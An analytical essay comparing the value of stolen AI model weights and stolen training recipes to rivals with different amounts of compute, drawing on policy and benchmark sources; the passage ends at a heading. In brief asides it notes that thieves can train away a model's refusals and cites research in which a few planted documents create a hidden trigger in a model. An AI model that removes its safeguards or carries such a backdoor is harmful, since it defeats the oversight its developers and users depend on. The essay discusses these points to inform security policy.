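# What stolen AI weights and stolen training recipes are worth to rivals with different amounts of computing power

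## Weights, recipes and computing power: what each gives its holder

A rival might want to steal two things from a company that trains a large AI model. The weights are the file of learned numbers that makes up the finished model. The training recipe is the know-how that turns data and a great many chips into a good model. A thief with the weights can use a model that someone else paid to train, while a thief with the recipe can train better models of its own if it has enough computing power ("compute"). The value of either theft therefore depends a good deal on how much compute the thief has.

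Stolen weights are probably worth more than a stolen training recipe to a small state with a few hundred AI chips, because it could not train such a model on those chips however much it knew. The recipe is worth more to a company whose data centres are as large as those of the lab it steals from. That company already trains models of that size, so the weights would give it one more model, perhaps slightly better than its own, while the recipe would improve every model it trains from then on. It is harder to say which is worth more to rivals in between. A large state that has many chips, but fewer than it wants because of export controls, could make good use of either.

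### What the thief carries off

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the program's outputs are good, and the developer then saves them in a file. *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), a podcast interview with Nevo, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, describes weights as the values a network uses to produce its output from a prompt. To use the file, its holder also needs the model's architecture (the layout into which the numbers fit), some engineering skill, and chips to run it on. Nevo argues that these extras are small compared with the cost of producing the weights. He adds that the developer's safeguards mostly stop working after a theft. The developer cannot monitor a copy that runs on someone else's machines,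 and the thief can remove trained-in refusals with a little further training.

The recipe covers the architecture, the preparation of the training data, the settings of the training run, and the reinforcement-learning methods (training by rewarding good outputs) that developers apply after the main run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, RAND, July 2026) calls this kind of know-how "algorithmic insights" and sorts it by stage into insights about training itself, improving a model after its main training, and running a trained model efficiently or getting better answers out of it. Only the first two belong to the training recipe in the narrow sense. The third would also interest a thief who took only the weights, since it lowers the number of chips needed to run them.

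The recipes that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe range from tricks that one researcher could explain in a few sentences to training pipelines with tens of thousands of lines of code. Their definition leaves out raw datasets and compute, so a thief with the recipe must still find both. Someone who studies stolen weights can work out some of the methods used to train them, but nobody can get the weights from a recipe without doing the training.

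### Compute and its three uses

Analysts measure a training run in arithmetic operations, written FLOP, and an organisation's total computing power in chips, usually as equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. The number of operations in a run is the number of chips multiplied by the peak speed of each (about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second for an H100), the fraction of that peak the run achieves, and the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 30% of peak perform about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations. This is within the range of 1 to 5 × 10²⁵ that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI's inputs, estimates for training OpenAI's GPT-4o.

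The leading labs own or rent far more than that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five labs it covers, at about 615,000. Some of its estimates have wide ranges, such as 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind. Epoch AI estimates the world total at around 20 million.

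Labs use this compute for final training runs, research experiments and inference. The final training run produces the model that the lab releases. Research experiments come before it and include small-scale trials, testing ideas that may fail, generating synthetic training data, and training whole models that are never released. Inference is running a trained model to produce output for customers or the lab's own staff.

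Where estimates exist, the final run is the smallest of the three parts. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that final runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024, about $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of money, and the shares of actual operations could differ because experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do. The OpenAI total also relies on figures the company showed investors before the year ended.

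Inference takes a large and shifting part of the rest. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on it in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and in 2025 it divided its compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development. For Anthropic in the first half of 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that serving customers took at most 27% of an $8.95 billion compute bill, and that training, research and internal use took at least 66%. The second figure includes some inference, since staff run the company's Claude models for their own work.

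Stolen weights and stolen recipes save a thief different costs. Weights are the product of the final training run and all the experiments that led to it, so a thief who has them skips both and pays only for inference. A stolen recipe spares the thief experiments, but the thief must still do the final run on its own chips. In OpenAI's case in 2024, a rival with every recipe would still have had to spend something like the $500 million for final runs, but would have avoided some of the other $4.5 billion. How much is unclear, since that money also paid for basic research and for work on later models.

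Denain and Wu looked for signs of this saving among companies that learn from the leaders by legal or semi-legal means. Such companies should need fewer experiments, so final training runs should take a larger share of their spending. MiniMax fits this pattern, but Z.ai does not. With three companies in the sample, they call the evidence inconclusive.

### Effective compute

A better recipe does something besides sparing experiments: it gets more out of each operation in the final run. If recipe A reaches a given level of performance with a quarter of the operations that recipe B needs, then A has an efficiency multiplier of 4 relative to B. The effective compute of a run is the compute it uses times the multiplier of its recipe:

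E = m × C

Here C is the number of operations in the run and m is the multiplier relative to a baseline recipe, for which m = 1. Two runs with the same E should produce models of about the same quality, even if one used far more chips. Developers trade one factor for the other. Epoch AI estimates that the final run for OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than the run for the earlier GPT-4.5, although the company probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 overall, including experiments.

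This example uses invented numbers. The lab trains with C = 10²⁶ operations and a recipe with m = 4. The company can also train with 10²⁶ operations, which takes about 43,000 H100s running for 90 days under the assumptions above. The small state can train with 10²⁴ operations, which takes about 430 H100s for the same time. Both thieves start with the baseline recipe.

| Effective compute of the best model each can have | Small state | Company |
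|---|---|---|
| With its own recipe (m = 1) | 1 × 10²⁴ | 1 × 10²⁶ |
| With the stolen recipe (m = 4) | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| With the stolen weights | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |

The recipe multiplies each rival's effective compute by four. This brings the company level with the lab, but the state reaches only 1% of the lab's effective compute. The weights give the state the lab's own model, which was trained with a hundred times the effective compute the state could reach with the recipe. The company gets a model of the same quality from either the weights or the recipe, but it can use the recipe again next year in a bigger run. Only measurement can show whether real multipliers are close to four, and some may grow with the size of the run.

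Economists call two inputs complements when having more of one makes the other worth more. Better seed and farmland are an example, since a seed that adds one tonne of grain per hectare is worth one tonne to a farmer with one hectare and a thousand tonnes to a farmer with a thousand. Recipe and training compute are also complements, as the multiplication in the formula implies.

Stolen weights also require compute, though for inference rather than training. Enough chips to hold one copy of the model will produce useful output, and more chips run more copies, so weights and inference chips are complements too. But a rival needs much less compute to start benefiting from stolen weights than from a stolen recipe.

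### RAND's two accounts

Much of the policy discussion has treated weights as the asset to guard first, a view that goes back largely to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024). The report gave two reasons for concentrating on weights. The first was that they are the "culmination" of everything expensive in AI development (compute, data and algorithmic improvements), and a thief who has them needs only inference compute and the architecture to use them. The report cited a training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and an inference cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. At those prices, now out of date, the money that trained GPT-4 would have bought more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

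The 2024 report's second reason for putting weights first was that they are easier to protect. A frontier model's weights fill terabytes, so a defender has some chance of noticing or blocking a copy, while an engineer can memorise an architecture and leave with it. The report's order of priority is therefore not quite a ranking of the two assets by value.

Nevo called the compute needed for inference "negligible", which seems right for a group that wants a model for a narrow purpose, such as help with a weapon. It is much less true of a rival that wants to use the model across an economy. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in six months of 2026 and reported that demand still exceeded its compute. Nevo drew a related distinction when Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights lose their value once the next generation of models arrives. He thinks their ageing matters for competition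 between countries, though a theft might still bring years of advantage, but that a newer model elsewhere makes no difference to someone who wants to do a single terrible thing.

Two years later, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended the earlier framework to recipes, which they describe as different in kind from weights. Weights give the thief "immediate, deployable capability", while an algorithmic insight gives a "generative advantage" because the thief can apply it to successive generations of models and adapt it to its own machines. They argue that this makes certain insights more valuable, in some respects, than any single model. Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had obtained the technique before its publication would have had no model to run, but could have improved every language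 model they trained afterwards.

According to the paper, a thief needs enough compute, data and engineering talent to use a stolen recipe, but one without chips could sell or trade it to someone who has them. The small state in the opening case might then prefer the recipe after all, if it had a rich buyer in mind.

The same chapter claims that stolen insights can let an adversary leapfrog its resource constraints, which is only partly compatible with this condition. Under the formula, a recipe with m = 4 makes up for a fourfold shortage of compute but leaves a hundredfold shortage mostly in place. The chapter's example is the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks after training with about a tenth of the compute. But DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.6 million covered only the final training run, and analysts cited in the report put its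 total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. The case is therefore decent evidence of what good methods do for a company with many chips, but weak evidence about an actor with few. It also didn't involve stolen recipes. The report attributes DeepSeek's results to its own innovations and to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another.

These claims rest on argument and illustration. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues state that they do not try to quantify the impact of any theft. The 20 experts they consulted rated how feasible various attacks were and how well defences would hold up, and the report leaves each organisation to decide what its own insights are worth. The value of a recipe depends heavily on the thief's resources, but the report gives no way to tell which theft would benefit a particular rival more.

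An analyst can start with the weights, which are the simpler case, and estimate how much better the stolen model is than anything the rival already has, how many copies the rival could run, and how quickly the model will age. For the recipe, the main unknown is how much compute it saves. The analyst can then compare the two estimates for rivals with different amounts of compute and adjust for export controls that limit some states' access to chips. The results need to be checked against what rivals have actually taken or hired people for. The last questions are whether a stolen recipe could cancel a lead in compute and how much confidence the estimates deserve.

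## Estimating what stolen weights are worth to a rival

People who put a value on stolen weights usually start from the cost of training them. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, for example, Nevo reasons that whoever gets the weights avoids spending "at least hundreds of millions of dollars", and probably much more counting talent and infrastructure. This is a fair estimate of what the developer spent but a poor guide to what the thief gains, because the figure is the same for a criminal group with a few rented chips and a company with a million chips.

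A company that could train an equivalent model, and intended to, would pay no more for the stolen weights than the training would cost. Most other rivals were never going to spend that money, so the theft doesn't save it for them. They gain the difference between what they can do with the stolen model and what they could have done without it. Estimating that difference requires knowing the best model the rival could have had anyway, how many copies of the stolen one it could run, what it wants them for, and how soon everyone else will catch up.

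### The best model the rival could have had anyway

For most rivals, the alternative to stealing weights is now an open-weight model, meaning one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download and run. A rival gains from theft only to the extent that the stolen model is better than the open-weight one.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, combines many test results into a single score. GPT-4 scores 126 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scores 158. Suppose that a small state whose own best model was about as good as GPT-4 had stolen the weights of GPT-5.5 when it came out in late April 2026. Three days earlier, the Chinese company Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K2.6, which scores about 152. The stolen model would have scored 32 points higher than the state's own, but only six or seven points higher than the one it could have downloaded. A company whose own model scored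 155 would have gained three points. These margins are rough, since Epoch AI's confidence ranges for Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 overlap.

Analysts more often express the margin as a lag in months. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or eight points on the index. Its October 2025 estimate, listed in *Open-weight models*, was about three months.

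The lag seems to be longer for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared open and closed models on 70 short cybersecurity tasks and on "cyber ranges", which are simulated networks that a model must attack in many steps without help. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, found that the best open model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and one released almost seven months earlier on the ranges. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported in October 2026 that Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

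*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) has the newest general figures. It counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights came out a month earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model, so an analyst should check the date of the last release before using such a figure.

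The true gap may be wider than these comparisons suggest. According to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier across several fields. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests. The post also warns that private tests may overstate the gap, because the people who run them often use outside hosting companies, which may serve the open models badly. AISI likewise thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

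Four months for general work and six or seven for hacking seem like reasonable working values for late 2026. The calculation is worth repeating with three and nine months to see whether the conclusion changes.

### How many copies the rival can run

A copy here means one instance of the model working on one task. The number a rival can run at once is

copies = (chips × tokens per second per chip) ÷ tokens per second per copy

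Servers work on many tasks at once, so the first rate is a chip's total speed across all of them, and the second is the speed of a single task.

The rival needs enough memory to load the model before any of this applies. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so the rival needs at least 25 of them. One loaded set of weights can then serve many copies of the model at once.

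Prices offer a way to estimate tokens per second per chip. AISI calculated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a cyber-range run of 100 million tokens costs about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and no developer sells below the cost of its chips, $85 pays for at most 34 chip-hours, so each chip must process at least 820 tokens a second. The same calculation gives at least about 1,500 for GLM-5.2.

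In its description of the range, AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack. A copy that used its 100 million tokens over the same 20 hours would process about 1,400 tokens a second. Most of those tokens are probably text the model rereads at each step rather than text it writes.

| Price that sets the throughput | Tokens per second per chip | Copies on 1,000 chips | Copies on 100,000 chips |
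|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | 820 | 590 | 59,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,500 | 1,100 | 110,000 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 58,000 | 42,000 | 4.2 million |

The Claude row is probably the best guide to a stolen American frontier model, but it is likely too low, because Anthropic's price presumably includes a profit. The DeepSeek row is about 70 times higher. DeepSeek may charge very little for text that its servers have already processed, or it may be selling at a loss, and either would make its price a weak guide to how much computing other models need. So the calculation gives an order of magnitude at best. Even the low row represents a lot of labour, because 590 copies working around the clock put in as many hours as about 2,500 people on a 40-hour week. Those hours are worth something only if the model can do the job.

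A thief should expect to run fewer copies of the model than the developer could on the same chips, because it has the weights but not necessarily the developer's methods for running them efficiently. It may also have older chips. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, point out that newer chips can improve inference by much more than their raw speed suggests. Converting old chips into H100-equivalents by speed alone would therefore overstate how many copies they can run.

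The two rates in the formula must also describe the same kind of work. A chatbot writes a larger share of its tokens than an agent on a cyber range does, and written tokens take more computing than reread ones. Combining the throughput in the table with the pace of a chat would therefore greatly overestimate the number of copies.

### What the copies are for

Espionage and hacking need very few chips. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI paid about $15 a task for Claude Opus 4.6 and $6 for GLM-5.2. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 each, starting from security fixes that had not yet reached users. At $2.50 an hour per H100, $1,000 rents 25 of them for 16 hours. A rival with barely enough chips to load a trillion-weight model could do that much computing every day.

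GLM-5.3 is free to download, however, so nobody needs to steal anything to repeat the Firefox test. Stealing a model is worthwhile only if it can do something the free one can't. In hacking, even a modest advantage may matter. In AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. A model that stops there is useless to an attacker who needs the later steps, so a model that is only a few months behind on average can be much worse for a particular purpose.

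A public service is at the other extreme. The $2.4 billion that Anthropic spent on serving customers in the first half of 2026 would have rented about 220,000 H100s around the clock for those six months at the same price. A rival with 1,000 chips can't run a service on that scale, and one with 100,000 could serve less than half as much even if it used them for nothing else.

In a short, informal post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money by selling access to a stolen model. He argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to match OpenAI's prices. If the stolen model were not yet on sale, the developer would release its own best model and undercut the copy. He also thinks a state would hesitate to offer the model openly because the developer could recognise it, for example by training the model to respond to a secret phrase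 and then typing that phrase into the suspect service.

These are good arguments about an open market, but they apply less well to a closed one. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, notes that American companies and China's internet controls both block access to the companies' services from China. A stolen model inside China would therefore compete with domestic models, which are cheap and good enough for many uses, rather than with the original. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. The commercial gain from stolen weights thus looks fairly small for a Chinese company with customers to serve.

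Automated research also needs many copies of a model, plus chips to run the experiments that those copies propose and code. On the low estimate in the table, a rival with 1,000 chips could run about 590 agents, but that would leave no chips for their experiments. Using a stolen model to speed up research therefore favours rivals that already have a great deal of compute.

If a model is already on sale, a rival can buy access instead of stealing the weights. At $85 a run, a rival could make more than 900,000 cyber-range runs on Claude before spending the $78 million that GPT-4 cost to train, and few rivals want nearly that many. Stealing the weights adds only what the developer refuses to sell, which is answers that its safeguards would block and access that it can't monitor or cut off. That could be worth a lot to a military or an intelligence service, but it is worth little to someone who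 wants help with ordinary software.

### Why an unreleased model is a stronger motive

Nobody can buy access to a model its developer keeps private, and no open-weight model is likely to match it soon. Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, emphasized this in his testimony to a US congressional commission in April 2026. He said that China's motives for stealing AI had been limited until recently. Leading models have since begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in hacking, and Anthropic had not made its strongest one, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. In Lohn's view, a state that wanted to know what Mythos could do would have to steal it.

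Stealing an unreleased model would also show a state how far ahead its adversary is and which of its own systems are at risk. That information has some value even to a state that runs only one copy. Lohn mentions another reason to break into these companies, a backlog of thousands of newly found software vulnerabilities, but a thief could take that list without stealing the weights.

Such a model's lead can be much larger than the usual lag implies. AISI counts Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing in 2023, and it cautions that its lag estimate of four to seven months doesn't predict whether open models will repeat those jumps. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found that it performed significantly below the most recent frontier models (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi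 K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026).

Banerjee is sceptical about most reasons to steal weights but makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research. He imagines a GPT-8 that OpenAI uses only internally and that makes its research five times faster. A country that stole it could use it to speed up its own projects by the same factor and perhaps leap ahead. If the model did not speed up research, he thinks stealing it might not be worthwhile, particularly because the theft would prompt labs to tighten security and the thief might get only one chance.

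The example assumes that a country that steals the weights gets the same speed-up as OpenAI. OpenAI's fivefold speed-up would come from a very large number of copies working on a very large programme of experiments. A country with a tenth of the chips would have fewer copies and fewer experiments for them to work on, so it would probably get a smaller speed-up, though the weights might still be worth much more than it cost to steal them.

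A state also has reasons to be wary of a model it steals. Lohn describes China's incentives as mixed because the government fears dependence on foreign technology and knows that a developer can shape a model's views or build hidden triggers into it. He cites research in which 250 planted documents were enough to create such a trigger. A state that ran a stolen model inside a ministry would have to consider that possibility, and if the model were unreleased, it would have no reports from outside users to check against.

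### How long the margin lasts

The lag of open-weight models also gives a rough estimate of how long stolen weights stay ahead of the free alternative:

months left = L − a

where L is the lag in months and a is the age of the stolen model since its public release. For an unreleased model a is negative. With a lag of six months, a thief that takes a model two months after release has four months of advantage, and one that takes it three months before release has nine. The analyst should also subtract the time the thief needs to get the model running.

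On the index that Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro took 64 days to reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 after that model came out. A thief who stole Fable 5.1 on its release day and spent two weeks setting it up would have had about seven weeks before anyone could download a model comparable by that measure. A rival with very little hardware waits longer for a comparable model it can run. Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier of a year or less before, but a rival with one such card couldn't run the stolen frontier model either.

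Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests the lag could grow to about nine months for Chinese models, which include most of the leading open ones, as access to rented chips tightens and American labs make it harder for others to train on their models' outputs. If it does, stolen weights will stay useful for longer, so measures that hold back open-weight developers also make theft more rewarding.

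The value of stolen weights depends as much on what the thief does during those months as on how many there are. A company that sells access to the model loses its advantage when the free alternative arrives, but an intelligence service that spends seven weeks breaking into foreign networks keeps the documents it took, and perhaps its access to the networks as well.

Once an open-weight model can help someone do a particular terrible thing, stealing weights for that purpose no longer gives them an ability they couldn't download. This qualifies Nevo's claim that newer models make no difference to someone who wants to do one terrible thing. The danger to the public remains, but it no longer depends on whether anyone stole the weights.

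### Nevo, Banerjee and Brundage on whether weights are the prize

Nevo argues for guarding the weights first because a great deal goes into making them and a thief needs little more to use them. Banerjee partly agrees, and says a thief who removed a model's safeguards could use it for surveillance and weapons development, among other things. He says other states might pay $100 million or more for a stolen model, but he isn't sure they would, because open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, and a buyer could not profit from serving the model and would learn little from the weights about how to build the next one.

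In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage answers two arguments that weight theft matters little. The first is that weights can't matter much if DeepSeek could reproduce OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length, for a few million dollars. Brundage disputes the figure and replies that even if it were right, the leading labs would by then have moved on to models that cost much more, such as GPT-4.5. The second is that a rival can train on a model's outputs (distillation) instead of stealing its weights. Brundage thinks people overstate how well this works. He had not seen proof that DeepSeek trained partly on o1's outputs, and even if it did, its R1 model still fell short of OpenAI's best on various benchmarks.

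He wrote the essay soon after the release of GPT-4.5 in early 2025, and open-weight models have since stayed within a few months of the frontier on general tests. That makes his first reply less convincing for the average released model. His main claim is that some weights will always be worth protecting, because they cost billions, or because their developer trained them on sensitive data or uses them for sensitive work. This claim is more modest and holds up better. He says that whether other weights are worth protecting is a separate question.

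Brundage also argues that recipes matter only because someone runs them on hardware to make better weights or to use weights better, and that most hardware runs models rather than training them. The spending figures for OpenAI and Anthropic only partly support the second claim, since both companies use about as much compute for training and research as for serving customers, or more.

Much of his argument, like RAND's in 2024, is that weights are easier to protect than recipes. He adds that few employees need direct access to the weights. This is a good reason for a lab to protect its weights first, but it doesn't show that a rival would rather have the weights than the recipes.

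Banerjee seems to be mostly right about the value of models that anyone can already buy. Their advantage over free models is small, and a commercial thief would struggle to use it. He makes an exception for unreleased models, where Nevo's case is strongest. Nevo is also right about attackers with a narrow, harmful aim, who need only a few copies and don't care about profit. A single price for all frontier weights will therefore be too high for most thefts and too low for a few.

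### What a thief can learn about the recipe from the weights

Stolen weights would be worth more if the thief could infer the training recipe from them. Banerjee thinks they reveal the architecture "but not much else", and Nevo says one can't always fully infer even the architecture.

How much a thief can infer about a model depends on how the weights are stored. Developers normally store them in named arrays, whose shapes show how many layers the model has and how wide they are. A bare list of numbers would be much harder to interpret. Some settings don't affect the shapes. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks, the file shows how many sub-networks there are but not how many should handle each token. A competent engineer could probably find the right number by trial and error, since a wrong one would give worse output.

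The rest of the recipe is harder to recover from the weights. Nobody can read off from them which data the developer used and in what order, which settings it tried and rejected, or what tasks it set during reinforcement learning. Banerjee mentions techniques that try to recover information about how a model was made from the model itself, but doesn't expect much from weights alone. He thinks more could leak if the developer had trained the model on its own internal documents, because the thief could then ask the model about them. One reader who replied to his post doubted that current models contain such material.

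A rival can also train its own models on the stolen model's output. Developers now hide much of their models' step-by-step reasoning from customers, partly to stop rivals from training on it, but a rival with the weights could see all of it and generate as much as its chips allowed. This would help the rival train a better model of its own without learning how the original was made. The benefit could outlast the stolen model, and it grows with the rival's compute.

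Banerjee adds that an attacker who can take the weights has probably also taken many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. An analyst with evidence of a break-in should therefore value the two together. The attacker would know how to run the model efficiently, and so could run more copies of it. It could also start using the developer's methods in its own training runs before its advantage from the weights ran out.

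## Estimating how much compute a stolen recipe saves

An analyst can estimate a stolen recipe's efficiency multiplier relative to the thief's own recipe, but can't test the recipe and compare its score with an open-weight model's, because there is nothing to test until somebody trains or runs a model with it. Estimating the multiplier is harder than valuing weights because hardly anyone outside the labs has measured it between two particular developers, and the figures people usually quote describe the progress of the whole field.

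### The compute each kind of recipe needs

Developers train a model in two stages. In pretraining, they feed it huge amounts of text and other data, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as highly data- and compute-intensive. In post-training, they refine the result, partly by reinforcement learning (RL). A lab has separate know-how for pretraining, post-training and inference, and a thief needs very different amounts of compute to benefit from each.

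A pretraining recipe needs the most. The thief has to carry out a large run of its own and, as with stolen weights, the result has to beat the best open-weight model. The recipe starts to pay when

m × C > E_open

where C is the thief's largest run and E_open is the effective compute of the best open-weight model. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, report that DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from late 2024, took 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia's H800 chips. If those chips ran at 30% of peak, that is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A thief whose stolen recipe was four times as efficient as DeepSeek's would need more than 7.5 × 10²³ operations to do better, which takes about 325 H100s for 90 days. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then. If the best one now embodies ten times as much effective compute, the thief needs about 3,250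 chips. A small state with a few hundred would end up with a model worse than the free one.

A post-training recipe needs much less compute, because the thief can start from an open-weight model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, lists an estimate that a single post-training method usually improves a model as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. It also puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold on science and maths tests. Some of these methods are already public, so the thief gains only what the stolen methods add to them.

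Many rivals could get enough compute for post-training. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that its researchers' own model-building pipeline used about 1.4 million GPU hours of RL, which about 650 chips could complete in 90 days. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that small teams, or even individuals, could use post-training and inference methods to improve public models even if they couldn't train one from scratch.

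An inference recipe saves compute as soon as the thief has a model to run. One example is multi-query attention, which changes how a model stores what it has already read. Sanderson and colleagues cite the original experiments, in which it left training speed almost unchanged but cut the time to write one token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. A recipe like this lets a rival run more copies of a model and also reduces the compute needed for RL, because the model has to write many attempts for the training process to score. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, generating these attempts used most of the GPU hours in the RL that trained the reasoning models.

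Nearly all published estimates of the multiplier concern pretraining, so it matters how much training compute now goes to RL. The frontier labs don't publish that figure. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* reports a share of 17%, excluding the compute used to generate training data in advance. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) calculates the best split of a fixed compute budget between pretraining and RL. RL's ideal share rose from about 20% for models with 50 million weights to about 28% for those with 680 million. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, and nobody outside the labs knows whether the trend continues that far.

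An RL share of this size is enough to lower the overall multiplier. Suppose RL takes a quarter of a rival's training compute and the rival steals a pretraining recipe with a multiplier of 4. Pretraining then takes a quarter of the compute it did before, but RL takes the same amount, so the whole job takes 0.75 ÷ 4 + 0.25 = 0.44 of the original compute, an overall multiplier of 2.3.

### The multiplier as a function of the size of the run

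The formula E = m × C treats the multiplier as a single number. Researchers who measure it use a function, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it as follows. If the old recipe reaches some level of performance with C operations, the new recipe reaches the same level with C ÷ f(C) operations. When f(C) is 4 for every C, this is the old formula with m = 4. When f changes with C, a thief whose own run has R operations gets an effective compute E that solves

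E = f(E) × R

The difference can be large. The lab from the earlier example trains with 10²⁶ operations and a multiplier of 4. The table compares its recipe, assuming that f grows as the fourth root of E, with one whose multiplier is 4 at any size.

| Thief's own run (operations) | Effective compute, constant multiplier | Effective compute, growing multiplier | Growing multiplier at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
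| 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 |
| 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 8.6 × 10²³ | 0.9 |

The lab would measure the same multiplier for both recipes and might not know which kind it had. A rival with a hundredth of the lab's compute would gain fourfold from one recipe but do slightly worse with the other than with its own methods.

The compute saved also depends on the recipe the thief would otherwise have used. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models. The efficiency of these models seems to grow by about 63% a year when compared with the LSTM, a type of network that was standard before 2017, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary modern model of the same size. For a serious developer in 2026, the right baseline is a modern recipe, because such a developer would already be using one.

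### Why the yearly trend is not the gap between two labs

The most widely quoted estimate in this field comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 paper by Ho and other researchers. Based on language models released between 2012 and 2023, it estimates that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. That is roughly a threefold gain a year, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 64 on updated data. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues quote the threefold figure next to their warning that theft could "compress years of AI progress". The figure alone doesn't show that a thief who is a year behind would gain a factor of three.

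The trend counts improvements that the whole field shares, so it doesn't measure how much compute a stolen recipe saves. The biggest of these improvements were public. Google researchers published the Transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, in 2017, so nobody has needed to steal it. A thief gains only from what the victim has kept secret, which could be much less than a year of progress, or more if the victim has been secretive for a long time.

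The paper's statistical model assumed that every lab had equally good software at any given time, which Ho now calls "clearly false", so the paper's estimate can't measure how much labs' software differs. Ho adds that, according to a critique by Parker Whitfill, the assumption could also have biased the estimated rate, perhaps making it as much as nine times too fast.

Newer estimates have the same difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models and 38 tests on a single scale and found that the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold a year. This required an estimate of how much extra compute raises capability, which they took from three families of Meta's Llama models. One family implied a fourfold yearly fall and another a twentyfold fall, and the full range ran from 1 to 50. They also assumed that the rate was the same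 for small and large runs, because they lacked the data to test it. Ho's best guess in the Epoch AI essay, with post-training included, is about tenfold a year, and he would not be surprised by anything from 2 to 50.

Some estimates that seem to confirm each other measure different quantities. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, compares three estimates of yearly improvement, all about three- or fourfold, and argues that their agreement is a coincidence. Two of them concern training, and the third concerns the cost of running models, which the post attributes mostly to distillation. The third is therefore the wrong number for estimating how much compute a stolen pretraining recipe saves.

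### How far developers differ

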